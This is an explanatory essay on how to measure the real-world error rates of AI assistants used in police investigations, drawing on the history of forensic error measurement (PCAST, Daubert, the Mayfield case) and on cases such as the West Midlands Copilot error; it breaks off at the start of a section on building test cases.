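# Measuring the real-world error rates of AI assistants in high-stakes investigative work

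## How forensic science came to measure its errors

An AI assistant's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, measured on cases where someone already knows the right answer. Police officers and prosecutors now use AI assistants to transcribe and translate recorded speech, summarize case files, search seized data, and draft reports, but few of them know how often the output is wrong in ordinary use. Police could put an innocent person under surveillance because of a mistranslated sentence, then continue the surveillance because a summary left out the person's alibi.

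Forensic science offers the closest precedent. Examiners compared fingerprints, bullets and hairs for decades without measuring how often they were wrong. They began to measure this in earnest only in this century, under pressure from the courts, a public failure at the FBI and two national reviews.

### Testimony without an error rate

In many forensic methods, an examiner compares an item from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with one from a known source, such as a suspect's inked print, and judges whether the two came from the same source. Examiners who saw a match often told juries so without reservation. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), gives several pages of examples. Witnesses had called themselves "100 percent certain", described their error rate as "zero"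 or "negligible", or said that a bullet came from one gun and no other gun in the world.

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. The unit had made 11 million identifications over 11 years, and the FBI knew of only one mistake. As PCAST pointed out, the witness had assumed that every mistake had come to light. Casework rarely provides ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the examiner. If an examiner wrongly matches a print to a suspect and a jury convicts, the conviction seems to confirm the match. The FBI's own later experiments suggested error rates closer to one in several hundred.

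Fingerprint examiners also had a doctrine behind the claim of zero error. They call their procedure ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. An examiner studies the crime-scene print, compares it with the known print and reaches a conclusion, which a second examiner then checks. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the profession had long divided errors into those of the method and those of the person. It held that the method had an error rate of zero and that any wrong match showed only that somebody had misapplied it. On that reasoning, no mistake could count against the method. The zero rate was also no help to a jury, since every identification a jury hears about comes from a person. The FBI Laboratory later took the position that ACE-V has no calculable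 error rate, because it has no inherent error but cannot operate without an examiner.

Jurors had little basis for discounting such claims. In an online experiment that PCAST cited, mock jurors guessed that a qualified examiner would wrongly match fingerprints from two different people about once in 5.5 million comparisons, and hairs or bitemarks about once in a million.

DNA analysis undermined confidence in older forensic methods. In the late 1980s, laboratories had no validated rules for declaring that two DNA patterns matched, and a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence in 1989. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then developed reliable procedures, and lawyers could have old evidence retested to check what earlier examiners had told juries. By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 convicted people in the United States. PCAST reported that roughly half of those convictions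 had rested in part on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. Stephan Cowans was wrongly convicted of shooting a Boston police officer and spent more than five years in prison after two fingerprint experts called a thumbprint "unique and identical" to his. Santae Tribble spent more than twenty years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst matched him to hair from a stocking mask. DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

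DNA could also supply ground truth for many cases at once. Experts in microscopic hair comparison had been testifying without any measurement of how often they were wrong. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to retest hairs that the bureau's examiners had matched under the microscope in real cases, and found that 11 percent of the matches joined hairs from different people. This figure is the share of reported matches that were false, which can differ widely from the false positive rate, the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly match.

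### What Daubert asked for

American courts had a rule that should have exposed the gap sooner. From 1923 many of them followed *Frye v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that a scientific technique must have won general acceptance in its own field. Under that test fingerprint examiners could vouch for fingerprint examination. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court replaced it for the federal courts. Trial judges were to act as gatekeepers and decide for themselves whether the reasoning behind expert testimony was scientifically valid. The Court named five things for them to consider:

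- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control its operation
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it

In 1999 the Court extended the approach to all expert testimony. In 2000 Congress amended Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to require that such testimony come from "reliable principles and methods" which the expert has reliably applied to the facts. More than half of the states have adopted similar rules.

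Defendants soon used *Daubert* to challenge fingerprint evidence, arguing that no research supported the method and no objective standard governed it, but they nearly always lost. According to the Inspector General, every federal appeals court that considered the question held fingerprint evidence reliable. In 2001, one of those courts credited the method with a low error rate, ten years before the first large study of that rate. *Daubert* invited judges to ask for an error rate but did not require them to exclude evidence that lacked one, so laboratories had little reason to measure it.

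### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and circulated the prints through Interpol. An examiner at the FBI Laboratory ran one of them through a computer system that searches millions of prints on file and returns those it scores as most similar. It returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner compared the prints side by side and concluded that Mayfield had left the one on the bag. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

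*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next. FBI agents put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that tied him to Madrid. On 13 April the FBI heard that the Spanish laboratory had compared Mayfield's prints with the one on the bag and reported a negative result. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue for the match. On 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, and on 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police told the bureau that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI Laboratory withdrew its identification on 24 May, and by then Mayfield had spent two weeks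 in custody.

Four examiners, one of them from outside the bureau, had made the same mistake. The Inspector General traced it first to the search. A program that searches millions of prints for the most similar ones will return the true source if it is on file, but it will also return the closest prints from other people. Daoud's prints were not in the database. Mayfield's print shared ten features with the print on the bag, in nearly the same arrangement. Examiners call two similar prints from different fingers a close non-match. After finding ten real similarities, the examiners began to see others in the unclear parts of the Madrid print, using Mayfield's print as a guide. They also relied on details so small that they vary between two impressions of the same finger, and explained away the differences.

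Other contributing factors are harder to establish. Members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought the second examiner's check was "tainted" because that examiner knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Inspector General did not find that this had clearly contributed to the error, but thought the risk serious enough to recommend new procedures. One examiner conceded that the laboratory might have looked again and caught the error if the candidate had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", according to the official review quoted in ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*.

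None of the FBI's own checks caught the mistake. It came out because a second police force examined the same print independently and found the man who had left it. Few cases get a second examination like this, so the number of errors that laboratories had discovered was little help in estimating how many they had made.

The FBI Laboratory set up a committee to examine the scientific basis of fingerprint comparison and say what research it needed. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, an article by Zarwell and Dutton for the Justice Department's research institute, describes the committee's work and the study that followed. In 2006 the committee found that fingerprint work involves more subjective judgement than, for instance, the chemical analysis of seized drugs, and it recommended testing examiners and their method together. In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit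 research company, published the first large study of that kind. The 169 examiners in it rarely made false matches but missed true ones far more often.

### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

While that study was in preparation, a National Research Council committee finished a review, ordered by Congress, of the forensic disciplines as a whole. The resulting report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), described a fragmented system with uneven training, few common standards and little peer-reviewed research behind many routine methods, rather than blaming a few bad analysts or laboratories. Forensic evidence, including bitemarks and firearm marks, was reaching juries "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing", in words that PCAST later quoted. Only DNA analysis had been rigorously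 shown to connect evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty.

The committee accepted that some evidence supports the belief that fingerprint ridge patterns are unique and lasting, but not that this made examiners' conclusions correct. It judged that ACE-V was too loosely specified to count as a validated method and did not guard against bias. It was particularly concerned about the old division between errors of method and errors of people. Some examiners had done badly on proficiency tests, which laboratories use to check periodically whether staff do their work correctly. The committee called for research into the basic validity of the methods in daily use. It also recommended removing public laboratories from the administrative control of police and prosecutors, as Houston later did.

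The government responded with a national commission and a new body for writing standards. Neither addressed which methods worked. In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do. Its members reviewed more than 2,000 papers, with advice from judges and statisticians.

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity that witnesses had tended to run together, neither of which can substitute for the other. A method has foundational validity if studies have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate it is, and the results are good enough for the job it has to do. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same result again on the same material, reproducible means that different examiners reach the same result, and accurate means that examiners are right both when two samples share a source and when they do not. Validity as applied concerns the particular case. The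 examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method correctly, must have used it correctly in that case, and must not claim more for the result than the studies support.

How researchers establish foundational validity depends on the method. Where a laboratory has written down every step precisely enough for a machine to follow, as with DNA from a single person, researchers can measure the accuracy of each step. Fingerprint and firearms examiners, however, decide for themselves which features to look at and how much agreement is enough. Because no one can inspect these decisions in the examiner's head, PCAST concluded that researchers have to treat the whole procedure as a black box, by giving many examiners many problems with known answers and counting how often they are wrong.

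Error rates had to be measured because the written standards of the time were circular. The firearms examiners' association allowed its members to declare a common origin when two marks were in "sufficient agreement", which it defined as agreement so close that it was a "practical impossibility" for a different tool to have made the mark. When PCAST objected to the circularity, the FBI Laboratory answered by defining "practical impossibility" as the certainty that comes with sufficient agreement, which was still circular.

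PCAST then applied its criteria to seven methods. It found adequate evidence for fingerprints and for DNA from one person or a simple mixture, but only within a narrow range for complex DNA mixtures. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one well-designed study. After responding to critics, PCAST had still found no studies supporting bitemark, shoeprint or microscopic hair comparison.

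### Objections and replies

The Justice Department objected on the day of publication. It said that PCAST had left out numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria, and that the omission "discredits the PCAST report as a thorough evaluation of scientific validity". According to its addendum (PCAST, 2017), PCAST asked the department and others to name the missing studies. Twenty-six parties answered and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already read. None of the papers changed its conclusions on the disputed methods. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

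Practitioners raised a more fundamental objection. Many of their organisations agreed that black-box studies were useful but held that research on how much features vary between people, long experience, or certification and training could also justify trust in a method. PCAST agreed that all of these were valuable but said that none could show how often an examiner is wrong. Even if no two fingers produce identical ridges, an examiner with a smudged partial print may confuse them, as happened in the Mayfield case. The standards subcommittee on hair analysis acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate of microscopic hair comparison but maintained that this made the discipline no less scientific. PCAST considered the unknown error rate the central defect. The fingerprint subcommittee compared examiners to doctors, who often treat patients on judgement when firm evidence is lacking. PCAST replied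 that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence governs their hunches. PCAST's argument is stronger, chiefly because none of the respondents could name another way to establish that a subjective method works.

PCAST conceded more on research priorities. The fingerprint subcommittee feared that black-box studies would use up the limited money available and leave too little for turning subjective methods into objective ones. PCAST agreed that for fingerprints, where good studies already existed, further black-box studies were likely to be less valuable than developing objective methods. It added that examiners in a discipline without such studies could stop testifying based on their subjective method and develop an objective one instead.

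Of these arguments, a dispute over software is the closest to the problem of AI. In a murder case in upstate New York, two competing programs for interpreting mixed DNA had given different results on whether a sample held a trace of the defendant's DNA. PCAST met the developers of both. One agreed that his program needed testing on many kinds of mixture. The other, Mark Perlin, argued that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to implicate the wrong person. His claim resembled the fingerprint examiners' doctrine that their method was without error. PCAST did not accept Perlin's argument. The mathematics was sound, but a programmer applying it must make assumptions about how DNA behaves in a sample, and those can be wrong.

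### Studies, declared tests and blind tests

A black-box study measures how often a method gives wrong answers when used by the people who normally use it. Researchers assemble cases whose true answers they know, give them to many practitioners, and score only the conclusions. They treat training, equipment, procedure and judgement as a single unit that turns evidence into an answer. Zarwell and Dutton trace the idea to a 1963 paper by the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge and give software testing as an everyday example, in which a tester who has never seen the code enters data and checks whether the expected result comes out. The study produces an error rate for the method across many users and cases, but does not measure how good any one user is. Participants also know that they are in a study.

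A declared proficiency test checks whether a particular examiner or laboratory can do the work, which is one part of validity as applied. At intervals, the examiner receives a test case, knowing that it is a test, and returns an answer for marking. PCAST warned against using the results as an error rate for the method. How much a pass shows depends on the difficulty of the test. An analyst who handles DNA from one person correctly has not shown that they can interpret a mixture from four. Laboratories buy the tests and want their staff to pass, which gives suppliers a reason to make them easy. The president of the leading American supplier said publicly, "Easy tests are favored by the community."

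A blind test is a test case that looks like real work and arrives through the normal channels, so the examiner doesn't know it is a test. Inspectors test American airport security this way by sending luggage with weapons inside through the checkpoints. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, so a declared test will tend to make them look more accurate than they are. Because a blind test passes through the whole workflow, it can also expose mistakes outside the comparison itself, such as a swapped sample or a misread result. Convincing test cases are hard to make because laboratories differ in the cases they receive and in what they tell their analysts, and examiners will notice a case that looks out of place. PCAST called blind testing the ideal and hoped to see it in wide use in large laboratories within five years, but thought it too early to require. Houston's laboratory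 had already begun using it.

### Why the history bears on AI assistants

PCAST's argument about the examiner's head applies almost unchanged to an AI assistant. A large language model, the kind of program behind most current assistants, computes its output from billions of numerical settings, and an investigator cannot trace a sentence in a summary back through them to check whether the model produced it on good grounds. Asking the assistant to explain itself only produces more output from the same program. Explanations from human experts deserved caution too. The FBI's examiners could point to many features in support of the Mayfield match, but some of those features were not in the Madrid print. Checking the answer against the source material is more informative, but much of an assistant's appeal is that it saves investigators the time this takes.

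As with forensic methods, investigators began using AI assistants on live cases before anyone had measured how often the assistants go wrong there. A police force that judges its assistant by the errors its officers happen to have noticed is using the same method that produced the error rate of one in 11 million.

PCAST applied its standard only to evidence in court and expressly excluded investigations, where police may follow leads from methods that no judge would admit. Much of what AI assistants do is investigative work of this kind. Mayfield never stood trial, but during the investigation the authorities relied on a match to put him under surveillance, search his home and office, and hold him in custody for two weeks. That is a good reason to measure errors in investigations too, even though no rule of evidence requires it.

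The comparison between forensic science and AI assistants is weakest when it comes to what a test result describes. A fingerprint examiner who takes part in a study is recognisably the same examiner a month later, but a supplier can replace the model behind an AI assistant without changing its name. Two police forces with the same product may also run it with different settings and connect it to different records. An error rate for such a system therefore means little unless the tester records which version was tested, how it was configured and who used it.

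## Deciding what is tested and what counts as an error

Before collecting test cases, a tester has to decide which system the error rate will describe and which of its outputs will count as errors. Both decisions depend on the work investigators give the assistant.

### What investigators use assistants for

In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within about five years. Forces are already trying out many of them. An assistant can transcribe an interview, translate the transcript into English and turn it into a witness statement in chronological order. It can summarise reports or body-camera video, or search hours of footage for a person on a bicycle. It can compare witness statements and pick out passages that corroborate one another, which investigators may treat as leads.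 It can draft the case summary that police prepare before a charging decision. In the United States, Axon's Draft One drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, began reviewing AI tools for digital investigation in January 2026. Its *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) says that most of these tools process, link and organise data, and some also transcribe and translate. Police forces had evaluated some of them and mostly reported gains in productivity, but the College wanted stronger evidence of the tools' impact.

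In November 2025 the research project PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop on how forces should evaluate language models. Over a day and a half, people from policing, government, industry and universities discussed the problem and tried out working systems. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Don’t Let AI Do the Policing*, describe the four use cases:

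- An officer finds a recording in a foreign language on a suspect's phone and uploads it to get a translated transcript.
- An officer records an interview in English with a vulnerable victim and uploads the audio to get a transcript for the case file.
- An officer films a public order incident on a body-worn camera and uploads the footage to get a short written summary.
- An officer takes over an investigation from a colleague and questions a chatbot about the case file to catch up.

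One participant worried that if the chatbot gets something wrong and the mistake survives the handover, it "is just going to persist".

### The West Midlands case

One such mistake became national news in Britain in January 2026. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, after West Midlands Police recommended it, the local safety advisory group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets. After heavy criticism of the advice, the group's chair asked the force to set out its intelligence in writing for an additional meeting on 24 October. In its report, the force said that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place.

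The chief inspector of constabulary looked into the report at the home secretary's request. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare it (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). Another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something a language model has made up. Guildford had told MPs the error came from a Google search, but he later apologised to them and admitted that the source was Copilot (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him (The Irish Times, 2026, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*).

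By August, Guildford had left the post, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) announced that it was investigating him and four others. One of them is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The Office has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The invented match was only one of the problems with the force's case against the supporters. The force had not mentioned it to the advisory group before the first decision, although Cooke thought that commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. The force included it in the justification it offered afterwards, when the group was supposed to consider the question afresh. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and attributed none of them to AI. For instance, according to the report, 5,000 Dutch police officers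 were on duty at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, and found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure.

Testing Copilot alone could therefore have helped the force anticipate only one of the eight inaccuracies. Such a test could have measured how often Copilot invents statements like this one, but not how often staff copy them into reports or how often a colleague catches them. The force's leadership also did not know which program had produced the statement, so it could not have looked up the right error rate even if someone had measured one.

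### Fixing the system under test

The system under test is the exact model, version, settings, interface, data connection and human procedure whose errors the tester measures.

Tests of chatbots' answers to questions about voting show why the interface belongs on the list. In early 2024, a group of election officials and AI researchers put such questions to five language models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. They used the models' developer interfaces, through which other software sends questions to them, instead of the apps that voters use. Burke (2024), in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, reports that a spokesman for Meta, which made one of the models, called the findings "meaningless" for that reason. That was too strong, since other companies build products on the same interfaces, but a test through one interface does not establish the error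 rate in another.

Testers have since become more open about this problem. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten American states from six models. They reached five through developer interfaces, which they warned may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Meta offered no comparable interface for the sixth, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and the researchers caution against comparing its results directly with the others. They also asked every question without any account history, which most real users have. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) made account history part of its test, and included a Google account that had browsed material sceptical of elections.

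The safest course for a police force is to test the product its detectives see on their screens, with the same kind of account. The model maker's consumer app may be the wrong thing to test, because it is a different system if a supplier has built the force's assistant on a developer interface and added its own instructions.

A force that did not record which version of the model it used may be unable to repeat or confirm a result. Calder and colleagues point out that even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently, so a tester needs to ask it more than once. The wording also affects the answer. Some products limit this variation by giving officers fixed questions, while others let them type what they like.

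Many investigative assistants search a store of documents for relevant passages before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes them less likely to invent facts but does not prevent it, because the search can return the wrong passages or miss the right one. Results on a small, tidy set of documents are weak evidence of how an assistant will perform on the force's real records.

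The human procedure is easiest to overlook because it is not part of the product. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue that a forensic examiner who departs from the written procedure is using a different method, and the performance data for the original method may not apply. The same is true of a detective who skips a required check or pastes a statement into a public chatbot because the official one is slow.

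Investigators often feed one tool's output into another. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of transcribing and then translating, which is also the workshop's first use case. Suppose the transcription tool gets 95 percent of sentences right, and the translation tool correctly translates 95 percent of the sentences it receives. If the errors are independent and the translation never repairs a bad transcription, only about 90 percent of sentences are right after both steps. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because mumbled speech is hard to transcribe and the odd text that results is hard to translate. The tester therefore has to compare the final English text with the original recording, as well as test each step separately.

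### A fictional police force

Northmere Police, a fictional force, illustrates the remaining choices. Its detectives ask an AI assistant roughly 20,000 questions a year about their case files, such as who saw the car, whether a suspect has an alibi, or what a witness said about the money. The assistant searches the file and gives a short answer with page references. Before testing the assistant, Northmere writes down the following.

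| Part of the system | What Northmere records |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's exact version identifier and the date of every change |
| Settings | The supplier's standing instructions and any setting that affects how much answers vary |
| Interface | The question box in the force's records system, as detectives see it |
| Data connection | Which documents the assistant can search, and how soon it can search new ones |
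| Human procedure | Detectives write their own questions and must open the cited page before acting on an answer |

### Choosing what to count

An error rate is a fraction, and the choice of denominator can change it greatly. Suppose reviewers check 100 of Northmere's answers, drawn from 20 cases. The answers contain 800 factual claims, and the reviewers find that 16 are false. The false claims appear in 12 answers from eight cases.

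| Unit | Number checked | Number with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Answer | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Case | 20 | 8 | 40% |

All three rates are correct. A supplier would probably advertise the 2 percent, and a defence lawyer would probably quote the 40 percent. The answer is the most useful main unit for Northmere, because a detective reads an answer and then acts on it. At 12 percent, about 2,400 of the year's answers would contain at least one false claim.

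Counting claims instead of answers helps the supplier find out what is going wrong and makes long and short answers easier to compare. If the supplier shortened every answer, the error rate per answer might fall just because each one contained fewer claims. Counting cases comes closest to the number of people whom errors could affect, but the resulting error rate also depends on how many questions detectives ask about each case. For a report or a witness statement, the document is the natural unit, because an officer signs it and passes it on as a whole.

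Errors in transcripts are usually counted by the word. To calculate the word error rate, the tester compares the transcript with a correct one, adds up the words that the system replaced, left out or inserted, and divides by the number of words in the correct version. If a suspect says "I did not hit him" and the transcript reads "I did hit him", that counts as one error. In a 3,000-word interview, it adds about 0.03 percentage points to the rate, the same as a missing "um" would.

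Workshop participants had little confidence in this measure. It counts missed speech and words assigned to the wrong speaker as the same kind of word-level mistake, and Ogbonna and colleagues advise against using it alone. They have similar reservations about the standard automatic scores for other tasks, such as BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, and ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary reappears in the new one. A summary that drops the word "not" can still overlap almost completely with the reference.

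Omissions need their own denominator, because a missing fact is not among the claims an assistant has made. Before scoring anything, De la Fuente and colleagues listed all the information a complete answer to each question would need. Northmere can do the same for its test questions. If the complete answers contain 500 essential facts and the assistant leaves out 40, it has omitted 8 percent of them. This also makes judging summaries less subjective. Officers may disagree about which summary is best, but they can agree beforehand that any summary of the evidence against a suspect has to mention the alibi.

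### Kinds of error

The definition of an error can affect the error rate as much as the choice of unit. In the election study, 29 percent of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Excluding answers that were merely incomplete reduces the figure to 12 percent, and also excluding those that were wrong only because they were outdated reduces it to 6 percent. The gap is wider in a study by the company Forum AI. Four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, but nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

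Publishing a separate count for each kind of error removes the need to choose a single definition of error. Six kinds cover most errors in answers to questions about case files. Suppose a Northmere file contains a shopkeeper's statement about a stabbing. She says she did not see Daniel Price with a knife, but her nephew told her that Price had one. She also says Price was in her shop at nine o'clock, when the stabbing took place several streets away.

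| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention | The assistant reports that she described the knife's black handle |
| Omission | A summary of the evidence on Price leaves out that he was in the shop at nine |
| Wrong attribution | The assistant presents the nephew's claim about the knife as the shopkeeper's own |
| Reversed meaning | The assistant reports that she saw Price with a knife |
| False link | The assistant connects Price to a robbery by another man of the same name |
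| False citation | The assistant cites a page that does not contain the passage |

Police trials have already produced inventions of this kind. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews. One draft described a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her. Calder and colleagues, who cite this case, also warn that a supplier might cause omissions deliberately, through safeguards against offensive language that can remove swearing from a transcript. Whether an act is an offence may depend on the exact words used. Wrong attribution is a particular risk when a language model corrects who said what in a transcript, because a model without special training for this task can introduce more errors than it removes.

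People make the same kinds of mistakes. The West Midlands report accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had gone into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report had reversed attacker and victim, and nobody has blamed AI for it. Before drawing conclusions about an assistant, a force needs to know how often its officers make such errors without one.

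Separate counts are useful partly because some errors are harder to find than others. A detective can expose a false citation by opening the cited page, but finding an omission may require reading the whole file, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. If Northmere's reviewers only checked each answer against its cited pages, they would miss most omissions and report an error rate that was too low. Citations don't guarantee accuracy either, and De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the chatbots' citation habits and their accuracy.

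Some faults do not fit the table because no individual claim is false. For example, a language model may rewrite two officers' statements about the same incident in nearly identical words, and a defence lawyer could then suggest that the officers had colluded. Northmere can record such problems separately and leave them out of the error rate.

### How much an error matters

One workshop participant said that a 95 percent accurate transcript may not be good enough, because the remaining 5 percent could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". The participant added that a transcript that is only 80 percent accurate might just be missing "ums and ahs". Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving more weight to errors that could cause serious harm, without ignoring the rest.

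Northmere grades errors as trivial, minor or material. An error is trivial if no reader would act differently because of it, and minor if it wastes somebody's time but changes no decision. It is material if it could change an investigative or legal decision, such as whom to arrest or whether to charge. Reversing what the shopkeeper saw or omitting the alibi would be material.

The grade has to be independent of the kind of error. The election study, for example, treated only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent of the total, as ones that could mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. But it had defined an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, many of the incomplete answers were just as serious.

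The consequences also depend on what would have happened without the assistant. If a video search finds some of the footage showing a suspect and misses the rest, police may still be better off than before, because nobody had the weeks needed to watch everything. Calder and colleagues use this example to argue that some omissions matter little. That holds as long as officers treat the results as a partial search. If they record that they searched the footage and the suspect was not there, the same omission could remove an alibi.

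Correcting an error does not always undo the harm. The same authors say that in England and Wales, a draft witness statement containing an invented detail should go on the schedule of unused material even if the officer removes the detail from the final version. The defence can then use the draft to suggest that the witness changed their story. Northmere's reviewers therefore grade what the assistant produced and record separately whether an officer caught the error.

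Prosecutors and other lawyers are well placed to grade errors, because they know how a mistake might affect a case later. Combining the grades into a single score would require someone to decide how many trivial errors equal one false confession. Publishing the material error rate alongside the total error rate avoids that decision.

### When the answer is inconclusive

Forensic examiners may report that the evidence does not allow a decision. Researchers have argued for years about how to count these inconclusive results, and the choice can greatly change an error rate. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of fingerprints from different people, wrongly declare five matches, correctly exclude 495 pairs and call the other 500 inconclusive. Their error rate is 0.5% if inconclusive results count as correct, 1% if they are left out, and 50.5% if they count as errors.

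| Treatment of the inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but part of the total | 5 ÷ 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Left out of the total | 5 ÷ 500 | 1.0% |
| All errors | 505 ÷ 1,000 | 50.5% |

Researchers at the FBI and Noblis used the first method in a study of handwriting examiners. The examiners wrongly attributed samples from different writers to the same person 114 times in 3,713 decisions, including inconclusives, a rate of 3.1 percent. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected that including inconclusives in the total amounts to counting them as correct. Without them, the rate was 3.6 percent. PCAST had also proposed leaving them out. The researchers replied in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) that they did not count inconclusives as correct when they calculated how often examiners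 were right, and that they had also reported the rate without inconclusives.

Few people defend counting every inconclusive as an error. Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas (2020) included it among four possible treatments, all of which they criticised. Dorfman and Valliant (2022) came closer to endorsing it, arguing that inconclusives are potential errors until somebody finds an objective way to sort them. On that view, the worst-case error rate is 50.5 percent.

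Dror and Scurich (2020) proposed counting an inconclusive answer as an error if the print contained enough detail for a decision, and as correct if it did not. A panel of independent experts, or the majority of participants in a study, would decide which prints had enough detail. If they found that 100 of the 500 inconclusive pairs allowed a decision, the error rate would be 105 in 1,000, or 10.5 percent. The proposal addresses a weakness in the first two methods. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, points out that the inconclusive option lets examiners avoid deciding on the comparisons where they are least likely to be right. An examiner who did so every time would have an error rate of zero but would not be useful.

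Critics replied that the proposal confuses agreement with accuracy. Whether a print is good enough for a decision is an opinion, unlike whether two prints came from the same finger, and a panel of experts can share a mistake. Weller and Morris (2020) preferred to report how often examiners gave each answer, separately for same-source and different-source pairs. Guyll and colleagues (2023) took the same position in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*.

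Swofford and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed the dispute and favored full reporting. They imagine two methods that each produce false matches and false exclusions 1 percent of the time. With the first, examiners return an inconclusive for 10 percent of same-source pairs and 40 percent of different-source pairs. With the second, these figures are reversed. An inconclusive therefore suggests different sources under the first method and the same source under the second, even though the two methods have identical error rates. The full table preserves this difference, and anyone who prefers one of the simple rates can still calculate it. They also accept that an inconclusive may be inappropriate if the method's written criteria called for a decision, but they treat that as a failure to follow the procedure rather than a wrong answer about the source.

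An AI assistant's equivalent of an inconclusive is an explicit refusal to answer or a statement that it cannot tell. Northmere can use Dror and Scurich's idea and avoid the main objection to it, because the force writes its own test questions and can check beforehand whether the file contains the answer. A panel would have to guess only where the source itself is unclear, such as a recording with a barely audible word.

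| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains the answer | Correct | Error | Missed answer |
| The file does not contain the answer | Not possible | Error | Correct |

Northmere publishes the count in every cell. It does not call a missed answer an error, because a detective who reads "cannot tell" knows to look elsewhere, but a high count of missed answers would show that the assistant is of little help. "The file contains no alibi" is different because it is a claim about the file, and it is false if the alibi is there.

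The rules also need to cover hedged answers. Kukucka wanted to count wrong judgements of "probably the same writer" as errors, like wrong definite ones. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use probable and definite conclusions to convey different strengths of evidence. Northmere records the hedge but still counts "the witness probably meant Price" as an error if she meant somebody else. Otherwise a supplier could lower the error rate by adding "probably" to every answer.

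## Building test cases with known answers

To score an assistant, Northmere needs an answer key written beforehand and good reason to believe that the key is right.

### Four ways to know the answer

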